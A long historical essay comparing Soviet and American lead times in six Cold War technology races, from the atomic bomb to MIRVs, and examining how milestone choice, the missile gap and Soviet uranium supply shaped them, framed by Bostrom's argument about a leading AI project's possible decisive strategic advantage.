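# Lead times in Cold War technology races: how far ahead the leader was, and what the gaps imply for a decisive lead

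## The six Cold War races and the argument made from them

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that began soon after the Second World War and ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The two countries never fought each other directly, but they competed for more than forty years to build new weapons and the rockets to carry them. Usually one side succeeded first and the other followed, after a gap that varied a great deal. The Soviet Union put a person in space about three weeks before the United States did, but it took four years to match the American atomic bomb.

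People worried about these intervals because of what the leader might do during them. In August 1945 one American aircraft with one bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima, and three days later another did much the same to Nagasaki. A state that alone has such a weapon can threaten its rival without facing the same threat, or strike first in the hope of wrecking the rival's forces before they can be used. The Soviet Union faced that possibility from 1945 until its first nuclear test in 1949.

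In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, wrote in his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that they thought they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), they feared that the Soviet Union could use its supposed lead to blackmail the world, or even to launch a successful first strike on the United States. So they pressed for a crash programme of American missiles, and some of them worked on it. The missile gap did not exist, but the belief in it sped up the race.

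### What the six technologies do

Six technologies carry most of the discussion that follows: two kinds of bomb, and four achievements in rocketry.

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and if enough of the material is close together, the chain reaction grows explosively in about a millionth of a second. The first American bombs had a force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses the heat and pressure of a fission explosion to force light nuclei (forms of hydrogen) to join together, which can release far more energy. The first large American device of this kind, tested in November 1952, had a force of about ten million tons of TNT, some five hundred times that of the 1945 bombs.

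Early on, both weapons had to be delivered by bombers, which take hours to arrive and can be shot down. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) removed the need for a bomber. A ballistic missile steers mainly while its engines burn, in the first minutes of flight, and then coasts along an arc like a thrown stone. EBSCO's *Rockets, missiles, and nuclear weapons* traces the type back to Germany's V-2 in the Second World War. The V-2 could reach London from the Dutch coast, while an ICBM can fly from one superpower to the other in about half an hour. In the 1950s neither side had a defence against ICBMs.

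Launching a satellite takes much the same rocket as sending a warhead to another continent, since the satellite has to travel only a little faster. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, on a version of its new long-range missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear U.S. and Soviet/Russian Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles, 1959-2008* (2009) explains the alarm in Washington: if Moscow could put a satellite into space, it could eventually put a nuclear warhead anywhere on Earth. Three days later, the Soviet government added to the near panic by announcing a successful test of a new thermonuclear (fusion) warhead. Ballistic missiles went to the top of President Eisenhower's agenda.

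Human spaceflight adds a cabin that keeps a passenger alive and a way to bring them back through the atmosphere. It had the least direct military use of the six races, but both countries launched their first people on converted missiles and treated the result as public evidence of whose science and political system worked better.

The last technology is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), one of several warheads on a single missile that can each be aimed at a different target. The American Minuteman III, in service since 1970 according to NTI's *United States Missile Overview*, can carry three. MIRVs let a country threaten several times as many targets with the same number of missiles. They also make both governments more afraid of a first strike, because an attacker may destroy several of the other side's warheads by hitting one silo with one or two of its own.

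### Bostrom's table

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared these six races in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to estimate how far ahead of its rivals a leading artificial intelligence project is likely to get. For most of history, a technological lead would have lasted centuries. By the book's dates, China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans mastered porcelain only in the eighteenth century, over a thousand years after Chinese potters of the Tang dynasty. Because knowledge now spreads much faster, Bostrom looked at twentieth-century technologies that the superpowers themselves considered strategically important, for military or symbolic reasons.

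Comparing such races requires three terms. The *milestone* is the event that dates an achievement, such as a first successful demonstration, a first weapon that a bomber or missile can deliver, a first military unit ready to use it, or the possession of enough weapons to matter in a war. The *follower* is the next state to reach the milestone after the leader, which Bostrom calls the "nearest laggard". The *lead time*, or gap, is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the milestone. For the fission bomb, with the first test explosion as the milestone, the United States is the leader (16 July 1945), the Soviet Union is the follower (29 August 1949) and the lead time is 49 months. A different milestone can give a different lead time for the same technology, and for missiles it does give a different leader.

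Bostrom's table, on pages 79 to 82 of the book, gives years for ten countries. Here are the two columns for the superpowers, with the gaps in months that he reports in the text.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Leader | Gap in months (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | Soviet Union | 4 |
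| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | Soviet Union | 1 |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | United States | 4 |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | United States | 60 |

The United States led in four of the races and the Soviet Union in two. The two Soviet leads were short, totaling five months. The four American leads averaged a little over three years and included all three of the long gaps in the table.

The six gaps total 154 months, with a mean of about 26 months and a median of 20. Neither is a typical lead, because three of the gaps lasted four months or less and the other three lasted three years or more.

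The table's fusion row lists a gap of 36 months but gives the dates as 1952 and 1953. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that involved fusion reactions, but Bostrom notes that the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb, one that drew most of its power from fusion, was a second design tested in 1955. The 36 months evidently run to that later test. If the gap is counted to August 1953 instead, the American lead in fusion bombs shrinks to nine months, the mean of the six gaps falls to about 21 months, and the median falls from 20 months to six and a half.

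The milestones also differ from row to row. The two bombs are dated by their first test explosions, and the two space achievements by their first successful flights. For the ICBM, Bostrom counts only deployed systems with a range above 5,000 kilometres, a stricter requirement than a first test flight. The American MIRV date is likewise the year Minuteman III entered service. The MIRV gap of 60 months appears to come from subtracting calendar years, which would make it accurate to within a year or so at best, whereas the one-month gap in human spaceflight is based on known launch dates (12 April and 5 May 1961).

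In every row of the table, the first two countries are the superpowers, and the third came a good deal later. Britain had an atomic bomb three years after the Soviet Union, France launched a satellite seven years after the United States, and China sent a person into space in 2003, forty-two years after the first two countries. The six gaps therefore measure the distance between the two best-funded competitors in the world at the time, each watching the other closely, rather than how fast a technology reaches countries in general.

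Bostrom calls the gaps very approximate. In a note on page 275, he explains that the estimates come from "a variety of sources" and that the length of a gap is often "somewhat arbitrary", since it depends on what one accepts as an equivalent capability. He adds that at least two countries were using radar within a couple of years of its introduction, but he could not easily find a figure in months, and radar is not in the table. He presents the six races as "some examples", not as a complete list of Cold War technology races or a random sample of them.

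Bostrom also says that espionage and published information helped many of the laggards catch up. He adds that a successful demonstration showed everyone else that the technology was possible, and that the fear of falling behind made them work harder.

### What Bostrom infers from the gaps

The table is meant to help judge whether a leader could obtain what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, which is technological and other superiority great enough to dominate the whole world. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes it as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". This requires much more than being ahead, or even being able to win a particular war. Bostrom also distinguishes having such an advantage from using it, since a state might be able to dominate the world and decide not to.

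The argument compares the gap between competitors, which in the table runs from a few months to a few years, with the length of what Bostrom calls the *takeoff*, the passage of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to a level far above it. A fast takeoff would last minutes to days, or at most weeks; a medium one, months or years; and a slow one, decades or longer. The Cold War gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the leading project would almost certainly finish before the next one began, and could have no close competitor. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably be making the transition at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Bostrom concludes that either outcome could easily happen in a medium takeoff.

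## How the choice of milestone decides who led: missiles, satellites and human spaceflight

In Bostrom's table, the United States leads the ICBM race by four months because he counts only deployed missiles. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM from Kazakhstan to the Pacific coast in August 1957, more than two years before either country had one on duty. The United States first flew a missile over its full intended range fifteen months later. If the ICBM is dated from those flights, the Soviet Union led, and the gap was almost four times as long as the one in Bostrom's table.

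The possible milestones run in rough order from a first demonstration through a deliverable weapon and a first operational unit to a militarily useful number of weapons. The last of these is the hardest to define because it depends on what a government wants the weapons to do. On 29 October 1957, soon after Sputnik, Eisenhower distinguished a successful test from a working force. He told his advisers that it would be interesting to see how soon the Soviets could make the "transition from initial test to a true operational capability", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

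### The ICBM at each milestone

The Soviet missile was the R-7, which Sergei Korolev's design bureau developed. The American one was the Atlas, which the aircraft company Convair built for the US Air Force. The R-7 first flew on 15 May 1957 and the Atlas less than four weeks later, on 11 June, and both flights failed.

After a second failure in July, the R-7 flew successfully on 21 August. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile* gives its standard test distance as about 6,300 kilometres, which took it to the Kamchatka peninsula in the country's far east. Each series of Atlas test missiles was meant to fly farther than the last. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, a history of the Air Force unit that ran the tests, dates Atlas's first full-range flight to 28 November 1958. That gives the Soviet Union a lead of 15 months.

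However, the Atlas flew 5,500 nautical miles (about 10,200 kilometres), some 60 per cent farther than the R-7 had. Earlier Atlas missiles, with a planned range of about 5,600 kilometres, had met all their test objectives in August and September 1958. If a flight of that length counts as the milestone, the Soviet lead shrinks to about a year.

The August flight did not give the Soviet Union a weapon either. A long-range warhead falls back into the atmosphere at around seven kilometres per second, and the air in front of it becomes hot enough to destroy an unprotected object. The R-7's dummy warhead broke up about ten kilometres above Kamchatka. On the next flight, on 7 September, the warhead apparently collided with the rocket after separating and also broke up. The first warhead to reach the target area intact did so on 29 March 1958. The clearest American equivalent came almost 16 months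 later, on 21 July 1959, when an Atlas carried a full-scale nose cone that the Air Force then recovered. But recovering a nose cone from the sea is a stricter test than seeing one arrive. An American aircraft had photographed an Atlas nose cone re-entering the atmosphere in February 1959, and using that flight instead reduces the gap to about ten months.

The United States took the lead at the next milestone, operational deployment. The Air Force accepted the Atlas on 1 September 1959, and the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and long-range missiles, declared it operational about a week later. Hallsell's *The ICBM turns 60* dates the first Atlas on alert, at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, to 31 October. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the R-7 launch facilities in Plesetsk*, the first launch complex at Plesetsk, a Soviet base north of Moscow,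 became operational on 15 December. The R-7 formally entered service on 20 January 1960.

The American lead was a little over four months if measured between the two official declarations, which is presumably where Bostrom's figure comes from. It was six weeks if measured from the first American missile on alert to the first working Soviet launch complex. The first American unit had only three missiles. Three Atlases of the operational type had exploded in tests that spring, and the first successful flight of that type was on 28 July, five weeks before the Air Force accepted the weapon.

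The two forces also differed in readiness. An Atlas crew could launch in about 15 minutes, according to the National Park Service's *The Atlas Missile*. Crews at Plesetsk needed seven or eight hours to prepare an R-7, and those at the test range in Kazakhstan needed 12 to 16, according to RussianSpaceWeb. An attacker with bombers already on the way could have destroyed the Soviet missiles before they left the ground.

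The gap looks largest when measured by the number of launchers. The Soviet Union built six R-7 launch pads, four at Plesetsk and two at the test range, and dropped its plans for others. The United States had about 130 Atlas launchers by December 1962, in addition to those for its newer missiles. Converting this gap into a lead time requires choosing a threshold, such as 100 launchers. The United States had passed that by December 1962 at the latest. A later American intelligence estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers on 1 October 1963, nearly all of them for missiles newer than the R-7. So the American lead was about a year, give or take several months. That is longer than the deployment lead, but the difference in the size of the two forces during that year is more striking.

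The definition of an ICBM also matters, because Bostrom's threshold of 5,000 kilometres excludes shorter-range missiles that both countries had deployed. In September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of about 1,300 and 2,000 kilometres, most of them within reach of NATO countries. The United States had finished deploying 60 Thor missiles in England in 1960, and these could reach the western Soviet Union. The United States could threaten Soviet territory without an ICBM because it had allies nearby, but the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States until it sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

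### The satellite that the United States could have launched

A satellite doesn't have to return to Earth, so Korolev did not need a working heat shield to launch one. The commission in charge of the R-7 had agreed to a satellite attempt if the rocket first flew well a second time. As The Space Review recounts, the September flight met that condition even though the warhead disintegrated. Sputnik went up on the next R-7, on 4 October 1957. The Soviet Union therefore had a satellite almost six months before it showed that its missile could bring a warhead down intact.

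The United States followed 119 days later with Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. Good evidence suggests that it could have gone first. On 20 September 1956 the US Army launched the Jupiter-C, a four-stage rocket built by Wernher von Braun's team, from Cape Canaveral with a dummy fourth stage. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space* describes a telephone call before the launch in which von Braun's commander, General John Medaris, ordered him to inspect the fourth stage personally and make sure that it was not live. The three live stages carried the dummy about 1,100 kilometres high and 5,400 kilometres downrange. A working fourth stage might have had enough speed to reach orbit.

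(That flight also went farther than Bostrom's 5,000 kilometres, eleven months before the R-7 did. Nobody counts it as the first ICBM, because the Jupiter-C could carry only a tiny fraction of the weight of a nuclear warhead over such a distance.)

The order grew out of a policy about spying. In 1950 Paul Kecskemeti, an analyst at RAND, warned that Moscow would see camera-carrying satellites as a serious threat. He suggested that the United States first establish a right to fly over other countries in space, starting with a small experimental satellite that carried no camera. In 1954 von Braun's team and the Navy proposed a satellite of about nine kilograms, under the name Project Orbiter. It would use mostly existing hardware, and many people expected it to be ready before any competing design (Drew Ex Machina, *America's First Satellite Almost*, 2015). But the launcher was a military missile,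 and its designer had built missiles for Hitler. In 1955 the government instead chose Vanguard, a Navy project based on research rockets, which looked more like science. Von Braun's team then received specific orders to forget about satellites, according to Time's *Reach for the Stars*.

The rocket available in 1956 was nearly the same as the one that launched Explorer 1, and the Army needed only 84 days to reach orbit once it had permission. But one good flight with a dummy stage does not prove that the complete rocket would have worked. Three of the six Explorer launches that the Army made with this type of rocket in 1958 reached orbit. At that rate, a single attempt in September 1956 would have had an even chance of success, and three attempts before October 1957 would have had an almost 90 per cent chance of at least one success, if the failures were independent. A success on the first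 try would have given the United States a lead of just over a year.

The Soviet lead in satellites also depended on Korolev's decision to put up a simple satellite first. He had originally planned to launch Object D, a scientific satellite of more than a tonne, but by late 1956 it was badly behind schedule. He had also heard about the Jupiter-C flight and wrongly took it for a secret satellite launch that had failed. In January 1957 he told the government that the Americans were about to try again, and asked permission to start with a much simpler satellite, which became Sputnik. Object D reached orbit only on 15 May 1958, as Sputnik 3, two months after the first successful Vanguard. If Korolev had kept to his original plan and Vanguard had flown on the same date, the United States would have launched the first satellite even without the Army's rocket.

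So the four-month gap is weak evidence of how far apart the two countries were in ability. American officials were following a schedule. Eisenhower said in a newsreel, transcribed in Footage Farm's *Ike Denies U.S. Lag In Missiles* (1957), that the satellite programme had "never been conducted as a race". The Soviet engineers were racing, though, partly because of a misunderstanding.

The Soviet Union was far ahead in payload. Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms, while Sputnik 2, which carried a dog into orbit in November 1957, weighed half a tonne. The United States led in military usefulness. It first recovered film from a reconnaissance satellite in August 1960, under the secret Corona programme, about 20 months before the Soviet Union did so in April 1962.

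### Twenty-three days or ten months

Yuri Gagarin circled the Earth once on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard flew 23 days later, on 5 May, which is the one-month gap in Bostrom's table. A modified Redstone missile carried Shepard to an altitude of about 187 kilometres, and he came down in the Atlantic fifteen minutes after launch without going into orbit. John Glenn became the first American in orbit on 20 February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

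Glenn's flight required a much more powerful rocket than Shepard's. Shepard's top speed was about 2.3 kilometres per second, whereas staying in a low orbit takes about 7.8. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram of Glenn's spacecraft needed more than eleven times as much of it as each kilogram of Shepard's. The Redstone could not supply that much energy, so Glenn flew on an Atlas, a missile that NASA, the American civilian space agency, first had to make reliable enough to carry a person.

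The Soviet lead was ten months if the milestone is a person in orbit, but only 23 days if it is a person in space. Shepard could have flown before Gagarin if NASA had been somewhat less cautious. It had a Redstone ready on 24 March 1961, nineteen days before Gagarin's flight, but flew it without a passenger as an extra test because the previous one had carried a chimpanzee higher and faster than planned.

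The later steps of the ladder fit human spaceflight badly, since neither country was trying to build up a force of astronauts. But Gagarin's spacecraft, Vostok, was related to a military project. Soviet engineers had been designing a reconnaissance satellite that would return its film to Earth in a capsule that could be adapted to return a person, and Drew Ex Machina's *Korabl Sputnik The Origin of the Soviet Vostok Program* (2020) traces Vostok to the same studies.

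### Why neither country got far ahead

Both rocket programmes began with the V-2. At the end of the war the United States brought von Braun and many of his colleagues to America under Project Paperclip. The Soviet Union took rockets, factories and other German specialists, and its first ballistic missile, the R-1, was a copy of the V-2. Both sides therefore started with the same working engine and guidance technology, and with people who had built it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas*, the first German scientists arrived in America in September 1945, the US Army Air Forces asked American companies for long-range missile designs barely a month later, and Convair had some ready by January.

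The United States then lost some of that time. The Air Force cancelled Convair's project in the late 1940s and returned to the idea only in January 1951, with a study contract. As late as 1953, it planned to have a working missile in 1965. It sped up partly out of fear of Soviet progress. Neufeld (1990), an Air Force history, describes how Trevor Gardner, a civilian official who pushed the missile programme, reacted to intelligence reports of a Soviet lead in missiles and to the Soviet announcement of a hydrogen bomb test in August 1953. On 14 May 1954 the Air Force gave the Atlas its highest development priority. Six days later, on 20 May, the Soviet government issued its decree for the R-7. Because the two full-scale programmes started within a week of each other from similar technology, a gap of many years would have been surprising.

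Once both governments were funding an ICBM, the main difference between the two programmes was the weight each missile had to carry. Korolev's engineers had first planned a rocket of 170 to 200 tonnes with a three-tonne warhead. In October 1953 the minister in charge of the nuclear programme told them the rocket must lift at least five tonnes, preferably six. He was relying on a hurried report by the physicist Andrei Sakharov about a hydrogen bomb design that the Soviet Union never built. The engineers had to start again, and the finished R-7 weighed about 280 tonnes and carried a warhead of more than five tonnes.

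The Air Force's 1951 study had also called for a heavy atomic warhead, at 8,000 pounds (about 3.6 tonnes). But American designers soon expected much lighter hydrogen bombs, so the Air Force could make the missile smaller. The Atlas that entered service weighed less than half as much as the R-7, about 121 tonnes with fuel according to Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*.

This difference explains much of the confusing pattern of Soviet and American firsts. A missile that can carry five tonnes to another continent makes an excellent space launcher but an awkward weapon. The R-7 needed enormous concrete pads, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* lists their expense and the hours of preparation among the missile's drawbacks. Because the United States could make lighter warheads, it built a missile that was easier to deploy but worse at launching heavy spacecraft. The Soviet successes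 in space were largely evidence that Soviet bombs were heavier, though many Americans took them as proof that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles generally.

### The missile gap

The fear of a Soviet missile force began with true reports. After the Soviet Union announced the R-7 flight in August 1957 and launched the first two Sputniks, American intelligence agencies produced a special estimate. It judged that the Soviet test programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort (CIA, 1975). That judgment was reasonable, but it was a mistake to infer from a first flight that a large force would soon follow. Ellsberg recalled in his memoir that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps even in 1959.

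Such numbers frightened people because Soviet missiles could threaten the bases of Strategic Air Command's bombers, which were still the main American means of retaliation. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, from about 1960, describes three possible Soviet programmes. Either of the two larger ones would threaten the bomber bases from the beginning of 1961. Under the largest, Soviet planners could by the middle of that year be highly confident of badly damaging most of the bases in one salvo. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an account by a veteran of the intelligence dispute, describes how John F. Kennedy blamed the Eisenhower administration for the missile gap during the 1960 presidential campaign, while newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none. At the time the Soviet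 Union had two working R-7 pads at Plesetsk and at most two more at its test range.

The agencies never agreed on a figure. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's 1960 forecasts. The table compares them with the later estimates and the actual force.

| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
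| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | no figure given here |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Later evidence | 4–6 R-7 pads | 105–120 (October 1963) |

Satellite photographs did much to settle the matter, along with intercepted communications and secret agents. The Corona cameras could photograph large areas of the Soviet Union in one flight. Analysts learned from pictures of the test range what an ICBM site looked like, then searched for the same layout along the railways that such heavy missiles needed. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where deployment was most likely, and many suspected sites had turned out to contain nothing. A memorandum from early that month, published by the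 Office of the Historian, still described a range of opinion from "a few" launchers to 125. The new joint estimate of 21 September was 10 to 25.

The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) also offers an explanation. The R-7 was powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy in quantity, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and press on with a smaller successor. Recognizing this improved the forecasts as well as the count. The new prediction for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, came close to what the agencies later found, whereas the CIA's 1960 forecast had been three or four times too high. The Air Force kept its estimate of about 50 launchers for mid-1961.

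Even the corrected figure was too high. Ellsberg, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, remembered the 1961 estimate as counting "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. The estimate's published text does not contain that number, but Plesetsk had four launch pads, so his memory was closer to the real force than the estimate was. The gap in deployed missiles favoured the United States by roughly seven to one.

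Some of the American missile effort came too early to be a response to the mistake. By Hallsell's figures, the budget for ICBM research and development rose from $161 million to $1.3 billion between 1955 and 1957, largely before Sputnik. Cuts in defence spending then slowed the programme. After Sputnik, the government lifted the restrictions and restored the missiles' priority, and in 1959 a supplement of another $1.3 billion followed to speed up production. In November 1956 the Air Force planned to have four squadrons of Atlas and four of Titan, a second ICBM, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years' Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. It ended up with thirteen squadrons of Atlas alone.

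Most of those missiles were in service only briefly. The Atlas used liquid oxygen, which crews had to load just before launch, and explosions during fuelling destroyed four of its silos. The Air Force already had the cheaper, solid-fuelled Minuteman on the way, and it retired the last Atlas in 1965, less than three years after finishing the deployment. It would probably have built some Atlases without the scare, since the programme had top priority from 1954, but it is much harder to see why it would have built so many when it was about to replace them.

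The false belief that the Soviet Union was winning also helped produce the four-month American lead in Bostrom's table. The Air Force completed its first operational launch complex months before the Atlas had passed its tests, and it put the missile into service well ahead of the target of 1960 to 1962 it had set in 1954. It moved this fast partly because it was under pressure to close the supposed gap.

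### The three rocket races compared

The table gives the leader and lead time at each milestone. For satellites, the closest equivalent to a deliverable weapon is a spacecraft that did a military job, so that entry uses the first return of film from orbit.

| Milestone | ICBM | Satellite | Human spaceflight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Soviet Union, 15 months (about 12 if shorter Atlas flights count) | Soviet Union, 4 months | Soviet Union, 23 days to a person in space, 10 months to a person in orbit |
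| Deliverable weapon or nearest equivalent | Soviet Union, 10 to 16 months | United States, about 20 months | Does not apply |
| First operational unit | United States, 1.5 to 4.5 months | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Militarily useful number | United States, about a year to reach 100 launchers | Does not apply | Does not apply |

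## What filled the four years before the first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb 49 months after the United States, and it had already been 49 months behind when its first nuclear reactor started working in December 1946. The choice of milestone therefore changes the measured gap very little, whereas with rockets it can change which country led. Obtaining uranium accounted for more of the Soviet delay than working out the physics did.

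A fission bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, or a larger amount of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest takes an enormous plant. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor can make it by keeping a slow chain reaction going in tens of tonnes of uranium. Some of the neutrons turn ordinary uranium-238 into plutonium, and chemists then dissolve the uranium to extract it. Soviet chemists got about 100 grams of plutonium from each tonne, according to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), so the five kilograms or so in one bomb took about 50 tonnes of uranium.

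### A laboratory of 74 people

The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists when Germany invaded in June 1941, but it had almost no uranium industry and had not found any promising deposits, according to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*. The invasion stopped all nuclear research. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the bomb project, spent part of the war protecting ships from magnetic mines.

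Spies reported that Britain and the United States were working on a uranium bomb. Stalin at first suspected a trick to make him waste resources, but in February 1943 the State Defence Committee, his war cabinet, approved a small project. Kurchatov set up Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow. In April 1944 it had 74 employees, including 25 scientists.

Kurchatov had already settled on plutonium as the most promising route. For that he needed an experimental reactor with about 50 tonnes of very pure uranium, embedded in graphite to slow the neutrons so that they would split more nuclei. The government's target for its first uranium mine was four tonnes of uranium salts a year, so the reactor would have taken more than twelve years to fill. A reactor that used heavy water instead of graphite would have needed far less uranium, but the laboratory had no heavy water, according to The New York Review of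 Books. In 1944 and 1945, miners in the Pamir Mountains were still sending ore down the paths on donkeys and the occasional camel. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Kurchatov had seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945.

Soviet leaders could have given him more help. They knew a good deal about the American bomb project but felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent, according to a summary of the historian David Holloway's research by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

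### The decree of August 1945

The bombing of Hiroshima changed Soviet leaders' minds about the atomic project within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree that put the project under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police and its prison camps. The committee could give binding orders to any ministry, and officials outside the project had no right to interfere in its work or even ask about it.

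This gave the project first claim on the resources of a ruined economy. Oleynikov mentions, for instance, that it had to compete for ore-grinding mills with the construction ministry, which wanted them to make cement. Much of the western Soviet Union was in rubble and badly needed cement.

It also gave the project prisoners. About 45,000 people worked on the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948, and Shamberg writes that most of them were prisoners. The Federation of American Scientists cites a reported 70,000 inmates from twelve camps. Another 7,000 prisoners helped build a plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235), at first with almost no machinery. If a prisoner beat his daily quota by a wide enough margin, that day counted as three days of his sentence.

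The scientists and managers worked under threat too. When the enrichment plant kept breaking down, Beria gave its managers three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", the dried bread that people took to prison, if they failed. They improved the plant, but it still could not enrich uranium beyond 75 per cent. The bomb design needed more than 90, so the Soviet Union did not have a bomb with uranium-235 until 1951. With fear and forced labour, the state could put up buildings quickly, but these methods helped much less with a technical problem that nobody yet knew how to solve.

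### Where the uranium came from

The United States and Britain had tried to keep anyone else from getting enough uranium. In 1944 they founded the Combined Development Trust to buy it up, and in 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, according to the Nuclear Museum. By the beginning of 1947 the American project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, more than two-thirds of it from the Congo (Wikipedia, *Manhattan Project feed materials program*).

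General Leslie Groves ran both the American bomb project and the Combined Development Trust. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), he wrote that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of countries *already producing* uranium. People often make the broader claim that the Trust held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, as Gordin does in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves put the Trust's share of large, poor deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, regardless of cost, at only 35 per cent, with Russia and Argentina holding the rest. He thought the Soviet Union could probably not use its ore unless it "completely disregarded" the costs.

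It did disregard them. In April 1945 the Central Asian mines had 565 workers, and by the beginning of 1950 they had more than 18,000. In 1947 these people processed about 2.7 tonnes of ore for every kilogram of uranium. Even so, most of the newly mined uranium came from Eastern Europe, where the Soviet Union set up mining enterprises in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland. Shamberg gives the yearly amounts:

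| Year | Uranium from Soviet Central Asia (tonnes) | Uranium in ore from Eastern Europe (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | no figure | 60 |
| 1947 | 66 | 209 |
| 1948 | 136 | 447 |
| 1949 | 200 | 979 |

None of this came soon enough for the first reactor, whose uranium came from Germany. Soviet physicists went looking for it there in May 1945, wearing the uniforms of secret police colonels. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a company had stored uranium in a town named Neustadt. There were ten Neustadts in the Soviet zone, and they found nothing in the first nine. They found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in the tenth, in barrels in a leather tannery's warehouse.

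Another group found nearly 100 tonnes at a factory north of Berlin. Kurchatov reported in 1946 that the searchers had brought back a total of 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds, whereas Shamberg puts the find at about 100. The first experimental reactor held about 45 tonnes of uranium and the first production reactor 150. Three hundred tonnes of oxide contain roughly 250 tonnes of uranium, enough for both reactors, while 100 tonnes would have filled only the first. Kurchatov's figure is probably the better one, since he was reporting on his own project at the time. In his letter of December 1945, Groves assumed that any atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tonnes of uranium and thorium, which the Soviet Union already had by either estimate.

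According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the captured German uranium saved a year. Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons institute, estimates that German resources saved up to five years. That estimate covers more than the captured uranium, since the project also depended on German instruments and chemicals, and some of the new ore came from mines in occupied Germany. For the captured uranium alone, the mining figures fit the one-year estimate better. By the end of 1947 the mines had supplied about 335 tonnes, more than the whole German find, so without that find the reactors would have started late, but not five years late.

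Uranium ore needed a lot of processing before a reactor could use it. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the production reactor took all the uranium available in the country in June 1948. By then the seized stock and the mines together should have supplied several hundred tonnes more than the reactor held. If both accounts are right, much of the uranium was not yet pure metal.

### What the German specialists did

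German expertise helped most in making uranium metal. Nikolaus Riehl had been chief scientist of the Auer company, which made the metal for the German atomic project. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, but he did not return home for ten years. He and his group set up production at Plant 12 in Elektrostal, near Moscow, with equipment from Auer's factories and the process they had used in Germany.

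The plant heated a uranium compound with calcium, which removed the other elements and left uranium metal. For a time the Soviet Union could not make the calcium itself, so it had it flown in from Bitterfeld in eastern Germany. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt, an American intelligence officer, describes how US intelligence learned that the Soviet Union wanted 30 tonnes a month, far purer than German industry had normally needed. In response, the Americans blocked sales of vacuum pumps and special steel for the calcium works. Lowenhaupt doubted that this slowed the Soviet project much, if at all.

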